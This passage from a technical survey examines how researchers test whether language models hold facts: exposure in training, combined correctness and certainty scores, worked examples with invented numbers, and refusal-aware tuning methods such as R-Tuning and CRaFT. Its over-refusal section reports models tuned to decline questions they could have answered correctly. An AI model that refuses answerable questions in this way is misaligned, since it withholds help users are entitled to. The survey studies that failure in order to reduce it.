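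Timing and repetition also mattered. Documents from early in this stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by its end. The average effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, and the same kind of threshold identified 79 percent of papers that appeared eight times. Banaei and colleagues measured whole documents, not answers to questions, and a small average effect could include a large change in the probability of one name or date. Their results therefore do not rule out that the model learned some facts from a single reading.

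In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) wrote biographies of invented people, mixed them into ordinary web text, and trained small models that saw each person between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. With less precise 4-bit arithmetic, a model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, even though its overall prediction error was only 2 percent higher. A model may therefore fail to learn a fact that another model learned from the same number of exposures.

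These models had only about 40 million parameters, and larger ones probably need fewer exposures. In LUMOS, all three models scored 20 to 25 points higher on subjects named once than on filtered events. Some of that difference may come from easier questions or from mentions under other names, which an exact search would miss.

Frequent exposure does not guarantee that a model will keep a fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested their billion-parameter model at regular intervals during training and found that it sometimes lost answers it had previously given correctly. This happened to about 5 percent of the facts in the most frequent group, those whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than 1,000 passages.

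## Combining correctness and certainty

Answer checking and uncertainty quantification measure different properties of a model's distribution over answers. Suppose two models both give the right answer to a question a probability of 0.3. The first gives the other 0.7 to a single wrong answer, for an entropy of 0.61 nats. The second divides it equally among seven wrong answers, for an entropy of 1.97 nats. Over many sampled replies, each model is right about 30 percent of the time. But only the second model, which is less certain, would pass a test that requires the most common answer to be right.

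How often a model is right therefore doesn't determine how certain it is. Certainty doesn't determine accuracy either, since the models that favoured Canberra and Sydney had the same entropy. Recording both scores lets a researcher distinguish cases that would look the same on one score alone.

### The four cases

An answer can be right or wrong, and the researcher can call it certain or uncertain by setting a threshold. Each of the four combinations has several possible explanations:

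| Case | If the model holds the fact | If it does not | If the test is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | it recalls the fact | it makes the same educated guess every time | the question gives the answer away |
| Right and uncertain | it recalls the fact unreliably, or knows several right answers | it guessed and was lucky | the program treats rewordings as different answers |
| Wrong and certain | the prompt or a stronger association leads it to another answer | it learned a falsehood, or a cue misleads it | the reference answer is wrong or out of date |
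| Wrong and uncertain | it cannot recall the fact from this wording | it is guessing | the question is vague |

Ye and colleagues add exposure in training as a third dimension and give each combination one interpretation. For example, if a fact appeared in the training data but the model answers wrongly, they take strong internal signals to mean "latent knowledge" and weak ones to mean that training has erased the information. If the fact did not appear but the model answers correctly, they take strong signals to mean that the model has generalised from rules it learned.

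These interpretations are better treated as hypotheses. A model may have seen a fact once and never learned it, so there was nothing to erase. A model that always guesses nationality from a surname would give consistent right answers about people it has never read about, though it has learned only a crude rule.

### An example with invented numbers

How much evidence certainty adds to a right or wrong answer depends on how often each combination of correctness and certainty occurs among facts the model holds and among facts it doesn't. Nobody can observe these frequencies directly for a real model, so the numbers below are invented. In this example, a model holds 600 of 1,000 facts. The researcher grades one reply to each question and measures certainty by how much further replies agree with one another.

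| Case | Facts held | Facts not held | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | 420 | 12 | 97% |
| Right and uncertain | 60 | 28 | 68% |
| Wrong and certain | 48 | 100 | 32% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 72 | 260 | 22% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 60% |

The model answers 520 questions correctly and holds 480 of those facts, so a right answer alone raises the probability that it holds a fact from 60 to 92 percent. Among right answers, the probability is 97 percent when the model is certain, as it is for most of them, and 68 percent when it is uncertain. A wrong answer alone lowers the probability to 25 percent. Certainty makes less difference for wrong answers, with 32 percent for certain ones and 22 percent for uncertain ones.

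In this example, a certain wrong answer is slightly better evidence that the model holds the fact than an uncertain one, because 40 percent of the wrong answers about held facts are certain, compared with 28 percent of those about facts not held. This result is fragile, since it would reverse if 180 of the 360 wrong answers about facts not held were certain, instead of 100. In that case, 21 percent of the certain wrong answers would be about held facts, compared with 29 percent of the uncertain ones.

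The available evidence does not settle which order is more realistic. Kim and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on semantic illusions, which are errors that a change of wording could correct, and on confabulations, which it could not. When they asked models only for an answer, the methods missed both kinds of error about equally often. If illusions stand for facts the model holds and confabulations for facts it does not, a certain wrong answer would raise the probability that the model holds the fact only from 25 to 26 percent. When the models could decline to answer, the methods missed a larger share of the confabulations than of the illusions, so a certain wrong answer would lower that probability from 25 to 19 percent.

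The 97 percent is more robust, but it assumes that a model rarely gives a right answer with certainty unless it holds the fact. This may be true of birthdays, but for countries of birth, educated guesses might produce 120 such answers instead of 12. Suppose the other 280 facts not held comprise 40 uncertain right answers and 240 wrong ones. A right answer alone would then imply a 75 percent chance that the model holds the fact, and certainty would raise this only to 78 percent. The multiple-choice results from LUMOS suggest that this is a real risk, because the models usually settled on one option even for events they could not have learned about.

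The result also depends on the share of facts the model holds. If it held only 100 of the 1,000 facts, as might happen with very obscure subjects, and the other rates stayed the same, a right and certain answer would mean a 72 percent chance that it held the fact.

### Drawing the lines

Researchers who combine the two scores define the cases differently. In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected six replies to each question at a temperature of 0.2, each prompted with a different solved example. They count a fact as known if at least one reply is right, and the model as certain if semantic entropy is zero. A fact is therefore "known and certain" only if all six replies are right, but it can be "known and uncertain" with just one right reply.

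The name "honesty" for the second dimension is misleading. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times is classified as "no knowledge but honesty", although it never answers that it doesn't know.

Dong and colleagues treat a model as lacking a fact if none of its six replies is right. They justify this by assuming that a model that holds the fact answers correctly half the time, so the chance of six failures is only 1.6 percent. But if the model recalls the fact only one time in five, six independent attempts will all fail 26 percent of the time. Attempts at a low temperature also tend to repeat one another, which makes six failures even more likely. Their rule shows that the model doesn't recall the fact easily, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't hold the fact.

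*HACK* (2025) also uses six attempts but keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly every time or never. Models were right all six times on about 66 percent of questions from one trivia collection and 31 percent from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. Dropping the questions in between avoids having to decide how many correct answers are enough, but it also excludes the facts that a model recalls unreliably, so the results describe only the clearest cases. CRaFT, a method for choosing training questions, also combines correctness with certainty.

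Researchers can avoid relying on a single cutoff by showing results for many. Calderon and colleagues report the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least a given percentage of the time, over a range of cutoffs. Low cutoffs show what a model can produce at least occasionally, and high ones show what it produces reliably. Their eight replies per question are too few to measure low rates well, because a model with a 10 percent chance of answering correctly has a 43 percent chance of getting all eight wrong.

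Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, use three groups, called mastered, confused and missing. They calculate average accuracy and uncertainty over several replies, then prompt the model to choose a group using these figures. Their measure of uncertainty, *U*, is the average negative log-probability per token. Across large numbers of replies, they found that

average accuracy ≈ a × e^−U + b

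where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. They describe this as an exponential decay, but e^−U is simply the average token probability (the geometric mean). The formula therefore means that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with average token probability.

That regularity is useful, but it holds only on average, so many individual errors can still be confident. The three groups have no separate category for these errors and so don't distinguish a model that is sure of a falsehood from one that has never encountered the fact. The distinction matters in practice because the first model needs a correction and the second needs the information.

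### KScope

Entropy also merges cases that a researcher may want to separate. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, compare a model that gives three options probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 with one that gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is about 0.95 nats in both cases, but the first model is torn between two answers and the second has a clear favourite. KScope therefore looks at which answers lead the distribution. With three options, there are five possible statuses:

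| Status | Leading answers | Right answer among them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | one | yes |
| Conflicting correct | two | yes |
| Absent | none stands out | not applicable |
| Conflicting wrong | two | no |
| Consistent wrong | one | no |

The researchers put each question to a model in 20 phrasings and collected 100 replies at a temperature of 1. They then applied four statistical tests in order:

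1. Are more than half of the replies invalid, for example because the model refused? If significantly so, the status is absent.
2. Do the valid replies differ from an even split among the options? If not significantly, the status is again absent.
3. Do two options lead the third? The test compares each possible pair of leaders with an even split and keeps the one that fits best.
4. Does one of the two leaders beat the other? If significantly so, the status is consistent, and otherwise it is conflicting.

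If three options receive 45, 45 and 10 replies, the first two tie for the lead, so the status is conflicting. If they receive 60, 20 and 20, the first has a clear lead, so the status is consistent. The reference answer then determines whether the status is correct or wrong.

Unlike a fixed cutoff, the tests account for sampling error. But they measure whether a difference is detectable, not whether it is large. If 100 replies split 52, 40 and 8, the lead of 12 is not significant and the status is conflicting. With 1,000 replies in the same proportions, the lead is highly significant and the status becomes consistent, although the model is the same. The "absent" status has a similar weakness, because failing to detect a preference doesn't show that there is none. The tests also assume that replies are independent, but replies to the same phrasing probably resemble one another, which would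 make some differences look more significant than they are.

Xiao and colleagues tested nine models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on two medical and two general question sets. The models more often consistently favored one answer, right or wrong, than split between several. When they split, the right answer was usually among those they favored. This suggests that a model split between two answers often has some relevant information, although a random pair from three options would include the right answer two-thirds of the time.

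Models also responded to evidence differently depending on the status. Giving a model a summary of a relevant text corrected more answers than giving it the full text in every status except consistent wrong. For consistent wrong answers, adding details about the source's credibility worked better. Wrong answers may therefore need a different remedy when the model is certain than when it is uncertain.

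The method can handle open questions if a program first groups the replies by meaning, but the researchers tested it only on questions with three options. For the general collections, GPT-4o wrote the two wrong options. The researchers also let the models reason before answering. The three-option format and the reasoning both make educated guesses easier, so "consistent correct" describes the model's answers but does not establish that they came from memory.

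### Right, certain and easily swayed

A model that answers a question correctly every time may still change its answer when the prompt contains misleading material. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added such material to the prompt, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. For example, the model first named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that answer.

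This result shows that agreement among replies to a plain question is poor evidence of how the model will answer when the prompt contains errors. It does not show that the model lacked the facts. The weights did not change, and a model trained to cooperate may defer to others even when it has the right answer.

Xu and colleagues looked for a better predictor in related facts, such as others about Viana's career. Their score multiplies the share of right replies to the original question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. If a model always answers the original question correctly and answers four neighbouring questions correctly 100, 90, 80 and 50 percent of the time, the score is

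1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4) = 0.77

A single neighbouring question that the model never answers correctly brings the score to zero, so the choice of neighbours matters. The 2,000 questions in the collection had about eight neighbours each on average.

Among questions that models had always answered correctly, the answers to those with high scores were harder to disrupt. When other speakers gave misleading information in one test, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the 35 percent of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35 percent with the lowest. Three other models showed similar differences.

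Knowledge of related facts is weaker evidence about whether the model holds the original fact. A model that has learned a lot about Viana is more likely to have learned which office he held, but it is also more likely to guess the office correctly without having learned it.

### Uncertainty before and after telling the model

Another way to bring in the right answer is to tell the model the fact and see how much its uncertainty changes. Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reasoned that if a model already knows a fact, being told it should hardly change the model's uncertainty. The researcher can put the fact in the prompt ("Paris is the capital of France. The capital of France is") or train the model further on it.

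The simpler version of the measure is the entropy before the model is told the fact minus the entropy after. The other version is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q), where *P* is the distribution before the model is told the fact and *Q* is the distribution after.

Suppose that three models all give Paris a probability of 0.9 and Berlin 0.1 once they have been told the fact:

| Before telling | Fall in entropy | Divergence |
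|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.9, Berlin 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris 0.5, Berlin 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Paris 0.1, Berlin 0.9 | 0 | 1.76 |

Entropy does not distinguish the first model from the third, because each is as certain afterwards as it was before. The divergence does, because the third model moved most of its probability to another answer. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions match, so it combines correctness and certainty in one number. Computing it requires knowing the right answer, which makes it closer to answer checking than to ordinary uncertainty quantification.

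To test the measures, Pezeshkpour needed facts that a model knew to different degrees. He took facts that BERT and T5, another early Google model, did not know, and trained the models on them, stating some facts less completely than others, as in "John is married to Niki", "Mark married to Emma" and "Liam to Ava". The models should have learned the more fully stated facts better. For pairs of facts, the divergence identified the better-learned one 74.5 percent of the time for BERT and 67.8 percent for T5. Entropy did so 72.2 and 66.4 percent of the time, and the rank of the right answer among the model's predictions only 51.6 and 30.9 percent.

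This supports using the whole distribution instead of the rank alone, assuming that each missing word makes a fact harder to learn. But some names may have been easier than others.

Another problem with putting the fact in the prompt is that the model can copy it. If a model copies every fact it is given, the distribution afterwards will look much the same for every question, so comparing it with the distribution before will add little information beyond the right answer's initial probability. Training the model on the fact avoids copying, but it takes a lot of compute and changes the weights the researcher wants to examine.

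The two ways of telling a model a fact usually gave similar results, except for many facts about places and languages. A summary by Megagon Labs, where Pezeshkpour was a research scientist, recommends further training for those facts. The divergence also did not reliably indicate errors in them. When InstructGPT wrote paragraphs about well-known subjects, the average divergence for places of birth was higher for facts it got wrong (2.50) than for those it got right (1.34), as expected. For countries of citizenship, the average was lower for facts it got wrong (0.58) than for those it got right (2.00).

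### Calibration-based probing

A researcher can also test how well certainty predicts correctness across a collection of facts. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) did this in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* with 7,731 facts from Wikidata, each with a fixed set of possible answers. They wrote each answer as a complete statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" or "Balach Marri died in Iran". For each fact, they rescaled the probabilities that a model gave to the statements so that they summed to one. They took the most probable statement as the model's answer, and the simplest measure of confidence is that statement's rescaled probability.

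They repeated this with five phrasings. Suppose the model's top answer is Afghanistan for four of them, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and Iran for the fifth. Agreement on Afghanistan is 4/5, or 0.8. Their preferred measure adds up the four confidences and divides by all five phrasings, which gives 0.6. This measure falls if the top answer varies between phrasings, and also if confidence is low within a phrasing.

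This average was usually the best calibrated. For OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, it differed from accuracy by 0.024 on average, compared with 0.154 for the confidence from one phrasing. Simple agreement did much worse on the Brier score, where lower is better. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement scored 0.110 and the average scored 0.076.

Part of this advantage may arise because Kissling and colleagues made the odd choice to score the lowest-confidence answer when the phrasings led to different answers. That answer will often be wrong and have a low average confidence, which improves the Brier score even though the model holds no more facts. A comparison using the most common answer would be more informative.

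The number of possible answers also affected calibration. Models were usually too confident when there were only a few options, and the calibration error for larger models levelled off once there were 15 to 20. Confidence measured with three or four options may therefore be unreliable. Kissling and colleagues warn that their figures are unlikely to apply directly to open questions, which have no fixed set of answers.

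Calibration-based probing shows how far to trust a model's certainty on a given kind of question. But a model that is rarely right can still be well calibrated, so researchers have to check the graded answers to find out what the model can recall.

### Two scores from the same replies

Agreement between the two tests can look like independent confirmation, but both scores often come from the same replies. With ten replies, and all the right ones merged into one group, the number of right replies limits the entropy:

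| Right replies out of ten | Lowest possible entropy | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

If all ten replies are right, the entropy must be zero, so reporting it adds nothing. Entropy can add the most information when few replies are right, because the wrong ones may agree with each other or differ. Using one set of replies for grading and another for certainty, as in the invented example, prevents a lucky run from affecting both scores. The scores will still be related, because both sets come from the same distribution.

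Doctors face a similar problem when they combine two tests for a disease. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that the accuracy of the combination depends on how the tests are related among people who have the disease and, separately, among those who don't. One simple rule they describe requires both tests to be positive, and another requires at least one.

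In the invented example, requiring only a right answer identifies 80 percent of the facts the model holds and wrongly accepts 10 percent of those it doesn't. Requiring an answer to be both right and certain identifies 70 percent and wrongly accepts only 3 percent. Accepting an answer that is either right or certain identifies 88 percent but wrongly accepts 35 percent. The strict rule suits a researcher who wants examples of facts that a model almost certainly holds. The lenient rule misses fewer held facts but produces many false positives.

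It is tempting to measure how informative each test is separately and then multiply the results. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, show when this works. Their example is a dog that barks more when its owner is out. Once someone knows whether the owner is home, the time of day says nothing further about whether the dog will bark, so the time and the barking are separate pieces of evidence about the owner. In such cases,

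odds(held | both results) = odds(held | first) × odds(held | second) / odds(held)

where the odds are the probability that the model holds the fact divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the invented example, the odds are 1/3 after a wrong answer, 4.18 after a certain one and 1.5 before either test. The formula gives odds of 0.93 for a wrong and certain answer, or 48 percent, when the true figure is 32 percent. The error is similar for the other uncertain cases:

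| Case | True share held | Share if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | 97% | 97% |
| Right and uncertain | 68% | 79% |
| Wrong and certain | 32% | 48% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 22% | 9% |

The formula fails because, among facts the model holds, 88 percent of right answers are certain but only 40 percent of wrong answers are. Multiplying therefore makes certainty seem much more informative about wrong answers than it is. Applying both tests to the same questions and directly counting the answers that are right and certain, right and uncertain, wrong and certain, and wrong and uncertain avoids this error.

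The grader can also make correctness and uncertainty scores correlate. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that random grading errors tend to pull an AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors related to the uncertainty score can favour one method over another. For example, the probability of a whole reply falls with its length, and some graders based on word overlap also give long replies lower scores. Part of the apparent agreement between probability and grade then comes from reply length.

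Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders on four models and four collections of questions. With several of the word-overlap and text-similarity graders, the length of the reply predicted errors about as well as uncertainty measures did. When language models graded the replies, length was the worst predictor. Language-model graders also agreed most closely with human judgments of 450 replies. The researchers recommend them, but warn against using the same model to grade answers and measure uncertainty, since its mistakes could then affect both scores.

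### A combined procedure

A researcher who wants to test whether a model holds a set of facts could proceed as follows:

1. **Write the questions.** Ask for one answer at a stated level of detail, with a date if the answer can change. Write several phrasings that add no hints. Xiao and colleagues found that their results settled down with 20.
2. **Sample the replies.** Ask without documents, search or answer options, and switch reasoning off. Draw several replies to each phrasing at a fixed temperature, and keep one set for grading and another for measuring certainty.
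3. **Merge by meaning.** Group the replies that give the same answer, then calculate agreement or semantic entropy for the certainty set.
4. **Grade.** Compare the answers in the grading set with the reference, using a different model from the one that merged the replies. Check a sample by hand, particularly certain answers marked wrong, which may reveal mistakes in the reference.
5. **Run controls.** Put similar questions about invented subjects, or about events after the model's release, through the same steps.
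6. **Count the four cases.** Choose the thresholds on separate questions, and apply them unchanged to the real questions and the controls.

We can use the controls to set a lower bound on how many facts the model holds without assuming how well it recalls them. Suppose the real questions give the totals in the invented example, and the controls fall into the four cases in the same proportions as the facts not held (3, 7, 25 and 65 percent). On the real questions, 33.2 percent of answers are wrong and uncertain. If 65 percent of the facts not held fall into that case, the facts not held can make up at most 33.2/65, or 51 percent, of the whole set. The model must therefore hold at least 49 percent of the facts (the true figure is 60 percent).

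The same reasoning applies to each combination of correctness and certainty. If at most 51 percent of the facts are not held, and the model gives right and certain answers for 3 percent of those, such answers make up at most 1.5 percent of all answers. Since 43.2 percent of all answers are right and certain, the model holds at least 96 percent of the facts behind them. For wrong and uncertain answers, the calculation gives no useful minimum, because facts not held could account for all of them.

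These limits are only as reliable as the controls. Invented subjects give a model less to guess from than real ones, so the true minimum may be lower. It helps to check how much the result would change if the controls had produced twice as many answers that were both correct and certain.

The researcher should report the four counts separately for the real questions and the controls, along with the thresholds and sampling settings. A single score would hide which follow-up each case needs. For right and certain answers, the researcher should mainly check whether the controls do equally well. For right and uncertain answers, the researcher should take more samples and check whether the question has several acceptable answers. Wrong and certain answers are a reason to check the reference and try other prompts. For wrong and uncertain answers, showing the model the original passage may reveal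 a fact that it holds but can't recall.

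## What happened when the tests were used to choose training data

Developers who train a model to admit ignorance have to decide which of thousands of questions it should answer. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies a right answer to every training question, including questions about facts the model doesn't hold. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue that this teaches a model to guess, because no training example includes an admission of ignorance. Refusal-aware tuning adds examples that include one.

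A training example should state that Hippolyte Le Bas died in Paris only if the model holds that fact, and should otherwise express doubt. Developers therefore have to test the model before they write the training data.

### R-Tuning

R-Tuning uses answer checking in its simplest form. The pre-trained model answers each training question once. If the reply matches the reference answer, the question goes into a "certain" set; otherwise, it goes into an "uncertain" set. The names are misleading, since one right reply shows little about how certain the model is.

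Each training example then contains the question, the right answer, the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and finally "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on the question's set. Even the "unsure" examples include the right answer, so tuning on them may teach the model some of the facts they label as uncertain.

In a variant, R-Tuning-R, a statement such as "The answer is unknown" replaces the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tried it on ParaRel, a collection of questions about facts such as a person's citizenship. The table gives percentages for a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, on new questions of the same kinds as those in training:

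| Version | Questions answered | Right answers among those answered | Right answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 100 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| R-Tuning-R | 44.0 | 87.1 | 38.3 |

R-Tuning-R learned well which questions the pre-trained model could answer. The pre-trained model correctly answered 78.5 percent of the questions that R-Tuning-R accepted, which implies that it was right on only about 12 percent of those R-Tuning-R refused. But ordinary fine-tuning changed which questions the model could answer. Even if the ordinarily fine-tuned model was right on every question that R-Tuning-R accepted, it must also have been right on at least 40 percent of those R-Tuning-R refused.

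Part of that improvement may come from learning which answers are common for each kind of question. On kinds of question not in the training data, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 34.5 to 41.8 percent. Still, a label based on one reply before tuning can be out of date by the time tuning ends.

### R-Tuning-U and average precision

R-Tuning-U replaces answer checking with uncertainty quantification. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and a program calculates the entropy of the answers. The half of the questions with higher entropy get "I am unsure", and the other half get "I am sure". The sorting needs no reference answers, although the training examples still include them.

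To compare the two methods, Zhang and colleagues had each tuned model answer test questions and then ranked the answers by confidence, which combined the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer. Average precision, or AP, measures whether right answers come first in this ranking. If Pₖ is the share of right answers among the top *k*, and Rₖ is the share of all right answers that the top *k* include, then in its usual form

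AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

AP is the average of Pₖ over the positions of the right answers. For the ranking right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the values are 1, 1 and 0.75, so the AP is 0.92. If both wrong answers came first, the AP would be 0.48. Random ranking gives an AP close to the model's accuracy, so a model can raise its AP by answering more questions correctly as well as by ranking its answers better.

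Each cell below gives the AP for R-Tuning and then for R-Tuning-U, in percent. MMLU is the collection of multiple-choice exam questions described earlier.

| Questions | 3B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, kinds seen in training | 93.2 / 93.3 | 93.6 / 94.4 | 94.4 / 95.4 |
| ParaRel, new kinds | 69.4 / 72.0 | 74.6 / 76.4 | 77.3 / 80.9 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 25.0 / 24.6 | 59.1 / 64.7 | 68.9 / 66.0 |
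| MMLU, new subjects | 24.8 / 25.5 | 68.7 / 67.7 | 77.4 / 72.7 |

R-Tuning-U scores higher in eight of the twelve settings, including all six on ParaRel. On average, it is 1.6 points ahead on ParaRel and 0.4 points behind on MMLU. The smallest model's MMLU scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so they provide little evidence about either method.

Zhang and colleagues also compared R-Tuning-U with a simpler approach, which fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and measures agreement among ten replies to each test question. R-Tuning-U had a higher AP in all twelve settings. This surprised them, because R-Tuning-U estimates confidence without repeated sampling. It was also better calibrated. However, it gave more right answers in most settings, which alone would raise its AP.

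### What better tuning shows about memory

The researchers acknowledge that they "only adopt answer checking and uncertainty quantification" to decide what is in the model's parametric memory. They say that searching the pre-training data by entity linking, as Kandpal and colleagues did, would be a more rigorous test, but they had found it too resource-intensive.

R-Tuning-U ranks questions by uncertainty and labels the less uncertain half "I am sure" and the rest "I am unsure", so the split does not estimate how many facts the model holds. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times to 700 of 1,000 questions. All 700 have an entropy of zero, but only 500 can get "I am sure", so the other 200 get "I am unsure". If the model gave the same answer every time to only 100 questions, 400 questions with varying answers would also get "I am sure".

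Zhang and colleagues support R-Tuning's split with entropy figures from GPT-3.5, not from the LLaMA models that sorted the questions. They asked GPT-3.5 each question five times and found higher entropy for the uncertain set in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the ParaRel questions sorted by the 13B LLaMA model, entropy averaged 0.74 for the uncertain set and 0.44 for the certain set. This suggests that the uncertain questions were harder for language models in general, as the researchers also interpret it, but it doesn't show that LLaMA lacked the facts.

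Some of the training questions did not test memory. Three of the five collections in the largest experiment (HotpotQA, WiCE and FEVER) supply a passage or other evidence with each question, so a wrong answer to one of these questions may mean that the model misread the text.

Higher AP is therefore indirect evidence about storage. Any split that puts harder questions in the "unsure" set might improve the ranking, whether the model lacks those facts, can't recall them or has trouble interpreting the questions. Tuning LLaMA on labels taken from another model's answers would be a useful control. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the general difficulty of the questions.

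### When the answers are whole sentences

R-Tuning-U counts two wordings of the same answer as different answers. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, tested how much this matters by tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on labels from R-Tuning, R-Tuning-U and semantic entropy. They tried nine entropy thresholds and kept the best, rather than splitting the data in half.

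Their score is the distance from a perfect model. If *c* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *w* the share it answers wrongly,

distance = √((w² + (1 − c)²) / 2)

Lower scores are better. A model that answers every question and is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.30, and one that refuses every question scores 0.71.

| Answers and test questions | Untuned | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy |
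|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, same collection as training | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| Short, other collections | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |
| Sentences, same collection as training | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Sentences, other collections | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |

R-Tuning-U did better than R-Tuning on short answers but much worse on sentence-length answers, presumably because the wording of sentences varies more. Merging answers with the same meaning removed the problem.

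The comparison on the same collection somewhat favours the entropy methods, because Tjandra and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used for scoring. The three methods rank in the same order on other collections, where this problem doesn't arise. R-Tuning scored worse than the untuned model in three of the four rows. The researchers suspect that training only a small set of added weights on 2,000 questions was not enough.

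They also used the model's own reply as the training answer for low-entropy questions. This requires no reference answers, but it trains the model to repeat its confident errors.

### Over-refusal

Refusal-aware tuning may cause over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered correctly. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which tuning on correctness labels cut accuracy from 45 to 29 percent on trivia questions and from 25 to 16 percent on Natural Questions. They trace the problem to two conflicts in the training data and propose a method, CRaFT, that uses both correctness and certainty to avoid them.

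A static conflict occurs when two questions have nearly the same hidden state but one is labeled with an answer and the other with "I don't know". The researchers found many such pairs, and they argue that training on them makes a model refuse both questions. Both labels may still be accurate, since a model can know the capital of France but not that of Toledo District, however similar the two questions look.

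A dynamic conflict occurs when tuning enables the model to answer a question that is still labeled "I don't know". To find such questions, Zhu and colleagues first run a "rehearsal", in which they fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers correctly and with certainty. They then test the copy on the full set. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 1,000 rehearsal questions, the probability of the right answer rose for 69 percent of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5.

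That figure includes tiny rises, such as from 0.10 to 0.11, so the model probably still couldn't answer many of these questions. On trivia questions, correctness was the share of ten replies that were right, and it rose for only 12 to 23 percent of the questions that had started below 0.5.

### How CRaFT selects questions

For multiple-choice questions, correctness μ is the probability of the right option, and certainty σ is negative entropy:

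σ = Σ pₐ ln pₐ

where *pₐ* is the probability of option *a*. With four options, σ runs from −1.39, when all are equally likely, to 0, when one has all the probability. The paper prints the formula with a minus sign in front, which would give the most uncertain questions the highest certainty. But its description and its stated range both fit the version above.

For open questions, the model gives ten replies at a temperature of 1. Correctness is the share of replies that exactly match the reference answer. To measure certainty, a program turns each reply into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then calculates the average similarity between replies, without using entropy. Similar-looking wrong answers, such as two dates in the same month, may therefore make a model seem more certain than it is.

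The change during rehearsal is

Δμ = μ after rehearsal − μ before rehearsal

(The printed version mistakenly subtracts certainty from correctness.) CRaFT then selects the training data as follows:

1. Questions with μ at or above a threshold become candidates for keeping their answers.
2. Questions with μ below the threshold and falling during rehearsal become candidates for "I don't know". Those that held steady or improved are dropped.
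3. From the first group, CRaFT keeps the questions with the highest certainty. From the second, it keeps those with the lowest certainty and replaces their answers with "I don't know".
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model, not the rehearsal copy, on this selection.

This selection method favours questions the model answers correctly and with certainty as examples of answering, and questions it answers wrongly and with uncertainty as examples of refusing. Questions it gets confidently wrong are the last to be selected as refusals, so the model gets little training in declining them.

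Zhu and colleagues argue that the certainty filter reduces static conflicts because certainty changes gradually with the hidden state, while correctness can jump. But the probability of the right option also changes gradually, and correctness jumps only when that probability crosses a threshold. A simpler explanation is that the filter removes borderline questions, leaving two groups that are further apart.

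### What certainty added

To score the tuned models, the researchers devised the Truthful Helpfulness Score, or THS. If *c* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers after tuning, and *c₀* and *w₀* the shares before, it simplifies to

THS = c − w × (c₀ / w₀)

The original model scores zero, and so does one that refuses every question or refuses at random. The penalty for a wrong answer depends on how accurate the original model was. LLaMA3 initially answered 66.8 percent of the trivia questions correctly and 33.2 percent wrongly, so each wrong answer cancels about two right ones. On Natural Questions, it initially answered 40.3 percent correctly and 59.7 percent wrongly, so each wrong answer cancels about two-thirds of a right one.

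One comparison isolates the effect of certainty. "Cor-RAIT" selects questions by correctness alone, and "w/o Flow" adds the certainty filter but leaves out the rehearsal. Each cell gives the percentage for Cor-RAIT and then for "w/o Flow":

| Model and questions | Right | Wrong | THS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, MMLU | 44.5 → 39.7 | 39.6 → 31.0 | 11.3 → 13.0 |
| LLaMA2, ARC-c | 55.8 → 51.4 | 38.1 → 32.3 | 11.1 → 13.5 |
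| LLaMA2, TriviaQA | 41.3 → 45.2 | 18.3 → 20.5 | 19.7 → 21.1 |
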